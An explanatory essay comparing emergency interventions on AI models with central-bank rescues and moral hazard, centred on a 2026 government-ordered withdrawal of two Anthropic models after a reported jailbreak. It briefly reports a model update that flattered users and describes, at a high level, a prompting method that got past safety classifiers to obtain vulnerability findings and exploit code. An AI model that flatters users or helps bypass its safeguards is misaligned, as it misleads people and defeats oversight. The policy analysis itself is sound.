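# How Rare Emergency Interventions on AI Systems Change Future Incentives

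## Emergency interventions on AI systems and the lender of last resort

An emergency intervention on an AI system is an unplanned act that stops, restricts or reverses the system because someone suspects a serious danger. The company that built the system may decide on it, or a government may order it. Such interventions are rare, and their immediate purpose is to limit harm. But they can also change what users, companies and officials expect in the next emergency, and therefore how they behave before it. A business that has lost access to a model overnight may start paying for a second supplier, and a developer that suffered little after a faulty release may test the next one less.

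Economists have long studied the same problem in bank rescues, and four of their terms apply here. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Credibility is the degree to which others believe someone will carry out a threat or promise. Constructive ambiguity means deliberately not saying whether, when or on what terms help or intervention will come. Stigma is the loss of reputation that makes firms avoid help or avoid reporting a problem.

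### Kinds of intervention

A shutdown makes a running system unavailable, temporarily or permanently. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which suspended internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. A rollback replaces a deployed model with an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT because an update had made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, as *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains.

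A recall withdraws a released model from its users, by the developer's decision or by order. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 at the end of the month. A pause is a halt in training, testing or release that is meant to be temporary. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts) on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened security and monitoring.

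In a routine retirement, a developer publishes an end date for an old model, and customers have time to move to a successor. Developers retire models because of their age and running costs, so a retirement reveals little about how a developer or a government will act when it suspects a danger. Emergency interventions come with little or no notice. Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the recall the same day.

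### The deployment-corrections framework of 2023

Public writing on how to restrict a model already in use was scarce when O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, set out a framework for it. The three worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. They argued that testing before release cannot catch everything. Some dangers appear only once a model meets real users and other software, and outsiders can make a released model more capable, for instance by giving it new tools or by building programs that let it act repeatedly without supervision. They sorted the possible responses into five classes:

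- restrictions on users, such as blocking particular people or admitting only an approved list;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering outputs, shortening the text a model can process at once, or limiting how far it can act alone;
- restrictions on use, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on web browsing;
- shutdown, which ranges from removing the model from the market to cutting the power, destroying the model, or barring its return until independent reviewers approve.

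Developers could combine these measures and trigger some automatically where people would react too slowly. A year later, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gave much the same list and described it as a spectrum.

Rollback has no class of its own in the framework, but it appears as a fallback for customers who lose the newer model. In one example, a developer finds that someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. Approved customers with safety-critical needs keep their access, and everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the developer fixes the problem. Under the framework, a developer might have to withdraw older versions too, if it could not tell whether going back would help.

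The framework's discussion of reasons not to act has held up best. Shutting down a model can break the products customers have built on it and send them to a competitor, who may be less cautious. O'Brien and colleagues expected this problem to grow as more users came to depend on each model. Their two historical examples were Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within 16 hours over its toxic output, and Galactica, a model that Meta withdrew after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues also warned that if correction tools existed, developers under competitive pressure might play down risks before release and rely on fixing problems afterwards. They called the size of that effect unclear and cited evidence on both sides.

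These arguments came from other industries and were not based on measurements of AI developers. The framework also assumed that the developer would normally decide, while regulators would be informed and might set standards, but in the recall of June 2026 the government decided. It excluded open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot withdraw the copies.

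### Why a single intervention carries so much weight

Observers learn much more from the recall of a leading model than from a developer blocking one more abusive account, because they have few recalls from which to predict what will happen next time.

A single intervention changes expectations more when there are few past cases. Suppose an observer with no initial view wants to estimate the chance that a government will step in when it suspects a widely used model of being dangerous. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such estimates, puts the chance at (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past emergencies and s is the number in which the government stepped in. With no past cases, the estimate is 1/2, and one emergency in which the government intervenes raises it to 2/3. After 100 emergencies and 50 interventions, one more emergency with an intervention would raise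 the estimate from 50 per cent to about 50.5 per cent.

The formula treats all emergencies as alike and assumes that observers have no other information. Real observers also read officials' statements and know who is in office. But from a single case they cannot tell whether what mattered was the flaw in the model, the company's relations with the government, or the timing, so two careful people can draw opposite lessons from it.

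The June 2026 order, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called "unprecedented", led to such inferences at once. Anthropic interpreted it as setting a general standard and warned that applying that standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. The company had an obvious interest in that interpretation, but its competitors had to consider it too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers in general to evaluate whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of users. This advice went to firms that the order had not named, though it does not show whether they followed it.

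### Bank runs and Bagehot's rule

A bank accepts deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for months or years. The little it keeps in cash is enough as long as few depositors want their money on the same day.

A bank that owes its depositors £100 and holds £10 in cash and loans worth £95 has £5 more in assets than in debts. Suppose a rumour leads depositors to demand £30 at once. The bank must raise another £20 by selling loans quickly, and if frightened buyers will pay only 60 pence in the pound, it must sell loans worth about £33. That leaves loans worth about £62 against remaining deposits of £70, so the bank can no longer repay everyone. Depositors who foresee this have good reason to withdraw first, even if they believe the bank is sound. Such a rush of withdrawals, called a bank run, can cause the failure depositors feared.

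Before the sale, this bank was illiquid. Its assets were worth more than its debts, but it could not turn them into cash in time. An insolvent bank owes more than its assets are worth, however long it waits. A lender of last resort is a central bank or other body that lends to banks in a panic when no one else will. It can save the illiquid bank by lending it £20 against its loans. The bank pays its depositors, waits for its own borrowers to pay, and then repays the lender. If the loans had been worth only £80 from the start, the same help would have let the first depositors withdraw all their money and left the lender or the remaining depositors with a £10 loss.

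The classic advice to a lender of last resort comes from *Lombard Street* (1873), by Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*. He had in mind the London panic of 1866, when the failure of Overend and Gurney, a highly trusted finance house, led the Bank of England to lend £13 million within days, starting from a reserve of £5.8 million. Bagehot gave two rules, which later economists usually divide into three: lend freely, on good collateral, and at a high rate of interest. Collateral is property that the borrower pledges and the lender can keep if the loan isn't repaid.

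Lending freely is meant to end the panic. Bagehot wrote that if the central bank turns away one borrower with good collateral, the news spreads through the market within half an hour and everyone grows more afraid. He cited the panic of 1825, when the Bank of England first tried to protect its reserve by lending as little as possible and the panic became extreme. The Bank then lent by every means it could find, and Bagehot credited this change with ending the crisis. One episode cannot prove that the lending was the cause, but the sequence fits his argument.

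Requiring good collateral protects the lender from loss and keeps insolvent firms from borrowing. Bagehot wanted the Bank to accept collateral that would be considered good in ordinary times, since even sound assets can't be sold in a panic. He thought refusing bad collateral would do little harm because unsound firms were a small minority. He meant the high rate to be a "heavy fine on unreasonable timidity" that discourages firms from borrowing just as a precaution and so saves the reserve for those in need.

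Economists still use the book. DeLong (2012) recounts in *This Time, It Is Not Different* that an interviewer asked Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, what in economics had helped in understanding the 2008 crisis, and Summers named Bagehot.

Bagehot also recorded how people come to treat one rescue as a promise of more. Some months after the panic of 1866, the Governor of the Bank of England told its shareholders that no one who offered proper security had failed to obtain relief. *The Economist* concluded that the Bank would do the same again. Hankey, a director of the Bank, called this "the most mischievous doctrine ever broached in the monetary or banking world", since it invited bankers to tie up their own money and count on the Bank's. But people had reason to expect help. An Act of 1844 limited the banknotes that the Bank could issue, and the government had lifted that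 limit in the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866. The limit was still law in 1873, but those three cases had been enough to make people discount it. Bagehot wrote that "the world confidently expects" the government to lift it every time.

### How the comparison maps onto AI

In both finance and AI, a few cases shape what everyone expects, but the interventions help and hurt different people. A bailout uses public support to spare a failing firm or its creditors from losses, so a bank that expects one has a reason to take more risk. A forced shutdown reduces the developer's revenue and damages its reputation, while protecting people the system might have harmed. A developer that expects one therefore has a reason to take less risk, provided it believes that shutdowns are triggered by danger rather than politics or chance. If anyone becomes less careful, it is more likely to be those who rely on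 the shutdown, such as a customer that skips its own checks because it trusts the government to withdraw a bad model.

Leaving a dangerous system running because too many people need it more closely resembles a bailout. Governments have rescued banks they considered "too big to fail", meaning that a collapse would have hurt the whole economy. If hospitals and payment firms came to run on one model, officials who suspected a danger might judge a shutdown worse than the risk. The developer would then keep its income while the public bore the risk, though without receiving any government money.

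A rollback can also resemble a bailout when it spares the developer most of the loss. OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o took about 24 hours, and its customers kept a working product throughout. Users bore any harm the faulty update had already done. The resemblance is only partial because OpenAI restored its own older model without public support.

| Act | Who is protected | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
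| Loan to an illiquid bank under Bagehot's rule | The bank, its depositors and other banks | The bank, through high interest |
| Bailout of an insolvent bank | Its creditors, and sometimes its owners | Taxpayers, or whoever funds the rescue |
| Forced shutdown or recall of a model | People whom the model might harm | The developer, and users who lose the service |
| Rollback | Users from then on, and the developer's income | People harmed before the rollback; the developer, to a small extent |
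| Pause | People whom the next model might harm | The developer, through delay |
| Dangerous but indispensable model left running | The developer and its dependent customers | People exposed to the danger |

A forced shutdown can harm users as well as protect them. O'Brien and colleagues warned that in some industries the sudden loss of a model could cause deaths.

Some of Bagehot's three conditions apply to AI systems better than others. Lending freely works because fear is part of what brings a bank down, so calming the fear removes much of the danger. Reassuring the public may save an AI developer's business, but a model that can help someone build a weapon remains just as dangerous.

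Lending only against good collateral requires an agreed way to tell sound borrowers from unsound ones. An AI model that is under a false alarm, or has a fault its developer can repair, is roughly like an illiquid bank, while a model whose danger no available fix removes is closer to an insolvent one. Officials have no equivalent of the ordinary market price to help them decide which they face. The dispute of June 2026 was about this distinction. As Anthropic understood it, the government acted because it had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The company answered that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak.

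The high rate has no direct equivalent in a forced shutdown, which involves no loan. The idea would matter if governments began to pay developers for withdrawing dangerous models. O'Brien and colleagues raised the possibility of financial incentives for careful decisions about shutdown. Such payments would make developers more willing to act, but they would also be a rescue in the banking sense. Full compensation would remove much of the financial penalty for having released the model, so the developer would have to bear part of the loss.

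Emergency interventions also raise the question of who is responsible for them. Bagehot complained that the Bank of England was already serving as lender of last resort although no law gave it that duty and some of its directors denied having it. The US government ordered the 2026 recall through export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Anthropic complied, and its statement about the recall asked for a statutory process by which the government could block unsafe models.

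## The government-ordered withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, a US government order took two of the world's most capable AI models offline, three days after their release. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The government has not published the order. Outsiders know about it from journalists who saw the letters, from mostly anonymous officials, and from Anthropic, which was preparing to go public and had good reason to defend its product.

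| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The president signs an executive order on voluntary government testing of frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved organisations |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Officials ask Anthropic to withdraw the models, then impose export controls; Anthropic disables both for everyone |
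| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets Mythos 5 return to an approved list of US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

### The release and Amazon's warning

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations search their own software for flaws before attackers find them. Everyone else could use Fable 5, which came with classifiers (smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block what looks like hacking). Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error.

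Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But relations were already bad. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces that quarrel to a contract dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

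The administration also had a newer grievance. It had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to Washington Post reporting that they relay, the episode damaged trust, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

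The events began with a complaint from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak of Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies' models, were a concern. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

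### The failed request and the order

Officials told Politico that they first urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government on the flaw (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but promised nothing, which Bessent called a "bad decision". *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar public account from David Sacks, a White House adviser, who said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused.

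Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic received. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. An official told Axios that talks had been going on for hours, since early that day. No public document shows which account is right. In both, officials demanded a withdrawal before any legal order existed, and Anthropic kept the models running. The letter arrived more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call, and Anthropic had disabled both models by about 10 p.m.

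Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, a letter to Anthropic. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

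Under the terms of the order, Americans could have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. This gave officials the full withdrawal they had asked for earlier that day.

### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can use these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had never issued one as broad as Lutnick's.

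Lutnick cited two legal grounds, set out in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

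The firm's lawyers found the use of these powers novel in several ways. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No rule had treated a model itself as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had issued opinions that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or code, is not an export. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked it. Lutnick had also used a provision about the intelligence services of particular countries to require a licence for every foreign national.

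The executive order of 2 June created a voluntary arrangement for developers to show models to the government before release. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the order expressly declined to authorise mandatory preclearance and supplied no legal basis for the directive.

Four members of Congress asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 Act. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and for the date of any earlier request to pause the model. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler testified at a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

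No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a US customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it struck down. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The next company to receive such an order will have to decide whether to comply without knowing whether it is lawful.

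### The dispute over the jailbreak

Public descriptions of the Amazon report come mainly from Anthropic and from an outside expert to whom Anthropic showed it. According to Anthropic, the researchers' prompting method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* had described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

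Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker only what other products already offered. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending software normally ask.

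The government has said much less about its evidence. A White House official told Politico that officials had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". Another official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns. He told the House committee that the order came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, was responsible for such assessments. S&P Global's account of the hearing contains no findings from such an assessment.

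Albergotti (2026) reports a rival explanation in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A person familiar with the matter said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised this with the company. The source is unnamed, but their account would explain why officials chose export controls.

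Anthropic and the officials seem to have been assessing different things. Anthropic asked what this jailbreak added to the tools already available. Officials, if the one who spoke to Axios was typical, asked what a model this capable could do once its safeguards failed. In Anthropic's terms, the Amazon researchers had entered the safety margin but not reached the dangerous abilities behind it. Even so, they had shown that the safeguards could be bypassed. The company also said that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, though it expected someone eventually would.

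CAISI is the body best placed to judge how serious the gap was. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards on a model that the government had forced off the market. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, published on the day the controls ended, and it doesn't say when the tests took place. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about what this jailbreak could do, but outsiders cannot tell whether the same method could have led to something worse.

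### The return and its terms

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington within two days of the order, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. A co-founder, Tom Brown, met Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role. People familiar with the talks said this helped reduce friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

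The models came back in stages. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes a 26 June letter in which Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" and dropped the licence requirement for providing Mythos 5 to named organisations or to Anthropic's foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies qualified. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands.

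Anthropic announced these changes and commitments on the same day:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases.
- The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, including some routine coding and debugging, which Fable 5 passes to the weaker Opus 4.8.
- Government testers will get expanded early access to models that push forward abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
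- When someone finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, Anthropic will quickly investigate it, notify officials and share its new safeguards for independent testing. Officials will also see its reports on misuse before publication.
- Anthropic will set up teams for research on shared government priorities and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research.
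- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry, including a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

Only the classifier has a published measure of success, and that measure covers one known technique. Anthropic gave no figure for the computing power and no deadline for reporting a jailbreak. It also acknowledged that its commitments to the government combined new proposals with existing work, since US officials had been testing its models before release for nearly two years.

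The government gave a shorter account of the agreement, in which Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, tell officials about malicious activity, and help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lutnick did not explain which of these commitments had changed the government's assessment, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear why officials had lifted the controls.

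The models' return was more structured than existing law requires. Access widened in steps, each of which Perez describes as conditional on evidence. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system could resume.

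### What another developer could conclude

Other developers could reach at least three conclusions about what brought the order on, and each would lead them to prepare differently.

Officials appear to have considered how capable the model was and who could use it, as well as how well its safeguards worked. The government's public case suggests that weak safeguards get a model withdrawn, and officials did act after learning of a jailbreak, which Anthropic blocked before Fable 5 returned. But less capable models that could do the same tasks stayed on the market. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned five days before Fable 5 because it was going to organisations that the government had approved. A developer who reached the same conclusion about officials' priorities would first release its strongest models to vetted users, and would worry much less about safeguards on models less capable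 than Mythos.

Fable 5 returned without safeguards that no one could bypass, although Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on them. Many security experts consider such safeguards impossible with current methods. Either officials dropped that demand or the accounts overstated it, and in both cases a developer could hope to satisfy the government by fixing the particular flaw it had complained about.

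Others suspected that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic. Nolan reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Anthropic was the only company known to have received such an order, and it came after months of conflict with the same administration. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and nothing in the published terms for the models' return concerned military use. OpenAI, which had a much better relationship with the White House, also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

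Bad relations could still have mattered in a less deliberate way. Officials had recently learned that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list they had approved. Anyone who already doubted the company's judgement about access would have been slower to accept its assurance, during a hurried series of calls, that a jailbreak was minor. If so, developers have reason to build trust with officials before an emergency. That might improve safety if they earn trust by being candid about risks, or it might just reward good lobbying.

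The third possibility is that the government rewards cooperation. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. The controls ended after Anthropic promised closer collaboration.

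Anthropic had cooperated a good deal before the release, but this did not prevent the order. It had given notice of its plans, and the US government was among the parties that spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards. In the month before launch, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. The new classifier and the new commitments came at the same time, so outsiders can't tell which of them ended the order.

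The facts best fit a narrower lesson, that developers should withdraw a model when officials ask and argue afterwards. Anthropic argued first, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days. A short voluntary pause would probably have done less harm to Anthropic, although officials might not have let it stay short. One person told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would not defy the White House. Developers who learn this lesson will obey more quickly, whether or not officials are right about the danger. They will have little reason to test more carefully before release, because careful testing did not protect Anthropic.

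Obeying an order may not protect a company from further orders for long. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus, which Reuters saw in October, warned investors that similar government actions could happen again. Companies routinely list many possible risks in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect, but it came three months after the company made its commitments to the government.

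## Moral hazard when a rescue or rollback is expected

Moral hazard arises here because a developer that expects to undo its next mistake as easily as OpenAI undid the April 2025 GPT-4o update has less reason to look for that mistake before release.

Carelessness counts as moral hazard only if the protection caused it. A firm that was careless before anyone offered help does not fit the definition, and neither does a careful firm that was unlucky. This causal requirement makes moral hazard hard to measure. Rescuers help firms in trouble, so rescued firms look riskier than others even if the prospect of rescue did not change their behavior. Moral hazard also depends on whether the people bearing the loss can see how careful the firm is. If they could, and charged it accordingly, the firm would again have a reason to be careful.

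### A worked example

Suppose a developer can spend £2 million on extra testing, which cuts the chance of a serious failure from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. A failure would do £100 million of harm. Without a rescue or rollback, the developer bears all of it through damages and lost customers. Testing reduces its expected loss by 0.04 × £100 million, or £4 million. That is more than the £2 million cost, so the developer pays for the testing.

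Now suppose the developer can roll the model back. A rollback stops a failure early and cuts the total harm to £80 million, of which the developer bears £30 million and users £50 million. Testing now saves the developer only 0.04 × £30 million, or £1.2 million, so it no longer tests.

The expected cost to society is the cost of testing plus the expected harm, whoever bears it. Without the rollback, it is £2 million + 0.01 × £100 million, or £3 million. With the rollback, it is 0.05 × £80 million, or £4 million. Each failure does less harm, but failures are five times as likely.

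A penalty of £25 million each time the developer uses the rollback would raise its loss from a failure to £55 million. Testing would then save it £2.2 million and be worth doing again. The cost to society would fall to £2 million + 0.01 × £80 million, or £2.8 million, lower than without any rollback. The penalty is not included because it only moves money from the developer to someone else.

| Situation | Developer's loss from a failure | Expected saving from testing | Does it test? | Expected cost to society |
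|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | £100m | £4m | Yes | £3m |
| Rollback | £30m | £1.2m | No | £4m |
| Rollback with a £25m penalty | £55m | £2.2m | Yes | £2.8m |

The penalty works like Bagehot's high interest rate, making help available but charging the firm that uses it. Testing is worthwhile for the developer only if a failure would cost it more than £50 million, so the penalty has to exceed £20 million. If the penalty exceeded £70 million, the developer would lose less by leaving the faulty model running than by rolling it back, and the full £100 million of harm would follow.

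This result depends on the numbers. If the rollback cut total harm below £60 million, society would gain from it even though the developer stopped testing. And if the developer had borne only £40 million of the original £100 million, testing would not have been worth the cost to it even without the rollback. The rollback would then reduce expected harm from £5 million to £4 million without making the developer any less careful. So a rollback weakens incentives most where developers previously had good reason to be careful.

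### The value effect

Protection can also discourage risk-taking by giving a firm more to lose. In *Bank Bailouts*, a 1999 working paper that became a journal article in 2003, Levy Yeyati and Cordella considered a central bank that commits in advance to rescuing banks in particular circumstances, such as an economy-wide shock. This commitment makes a bank more likely to survive events it did not cause, which makes its future business more valuable and gives it a stronger reason not to gamble. Levy Yeyati and Cordella called this the value effect and showed that it can more than outweigh moral hazard under such a policy.

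Suppose a developer is considering the same £2 million of testing, and a failure would cost it its future business, which is worth £60 million if nothing else goes wrong. But there is an even chance that an outside event, such as a public backlash after a rival's accident, will destroy the business anyway. The developer's own carelessness then puts only £30 million at risk on average, so testing saves it £1.2 million, less than the testing costs. If a government reliably protected the developer from outside events, the full £60 million would be at stake. Testing would save £2.4 million, and the developer would test.

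This works only if the protection excludes failures the developer causes. If the government also rescued the business after those failures, the developer would save nothing by testing.

Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, reached a similar conclusion about banks that can fail because other banks do. Bailouts that protect them from contagion may make them more prudent, especially when contagion is likely and banks gain little from the bailout itself.

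Rolling back a faulty AI model protects a developer mainly from its own mistakes, so the value effect gives little reason to think rollbacks make developers more careful. A closer equivalent would be a government's promise not to withdraw one company's model just because a rival's model had failed. Such a promise could make developers more careful if they believed it and officials could tell a developer's own failures from its rivals'.

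### What happened when Germany ended its guarantees

Banking offers a way to test both effects. Until 2001, the German state guaranteed the debts of the country's public savings banks, so their lenders had little reason to worry about how the banks used the money. The guarantees ended after private banks complained that they were an unlawful subsidy under European rules. Because the change came from a legal dispute, economists could compare the savings banks' behaviour before and after it without a banking crisis confusing the results.

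Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, examined the savings banks' business borrowers from 1996 to 2006. They measured each borrower's safety with a Z-score, which is calculated from a company's accounts and is higher for companies less likely to fail. After the guarantees ended, the average borrower's Z-score rose by 7.5 per cent and the average loan shrank by 17.2 per cent. The banks had stopped lending to their riskiest customers. They also charged the remaining borrowers 0.46 percentage points more interest, although these borrowers were safer. Risk fell most at the banks that had gained most from the guarantees.

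In a later version with data on 87,702 borrowers, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012) estimated almost the same changes in safety and loan size, but a rise in interest rates nearly twice as large, at 0.88 percentage points. In the published article, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) compared 452 savings banks with 877 other German banks that the guarantees had not covered. The other banks did not become more cautious, so a general change in the German economy is less likely to explain the result.

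Körner and Schnabel (2013) studied the same reform in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* and found the opposite, that savings banks took more risk after the guarantees ended. They traced this to the Landesbanken, large regional banks that the savings banks partly owned. The Landesbanken had to pay more to borrow once they lost their own guarantees, and the higher costs spread to the savings banks. This made the savings banks' future business worth less, so they had less to lose by taking risks.

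According to Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014), in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, the Landesbanken themselves also became less careful after July 2001. They lent to riskier companies than other banks did and charged them lower interest rates. The change was greatest at the Landesbanken whose future business had lost the most value, as the value effect would predict.

The way Germany ended the guarantees probably made this worse. The Landesbanken knew in July 2001 that they would lose their advantage, but they could keep issuing guaranteed debt until July 2005. Their prospects worsened at once, but for four years their lenders had no new reason to watch them closely. They borrowed heavily in that time. Seven of them came to sponsor an average of 7 per cent of the world market in asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt backed by assets such as mortgages.

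The findings on the Landesbanken can be reconciled with those of Gropp and colleagues because the two kinds of bank did different business, but the findings on the savings banks conflict directly. Savings banks relied mostly on insured deposits, so it is not obvious why their depositors would have begun to watch them more closely. However, Gropp and colleagues found that investors demanded higher interest on the savings banks' bonds as soon as the decision became public. The German reform is good evidence that guarantees change how banks behave, but it does not settle whether moral hazard or the value effect is generally stronger.

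### Banks that expected a rescue

Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, studied rescues of individual German banks between 1995 and 2006. They estimated each bank's chance of a rescue if it got into trouble, partly from political conditions in its region, which they assumed influenced who got help but not how riskily banks did business. They then checked whether banks with a better chance of rescue got into trouble more often.

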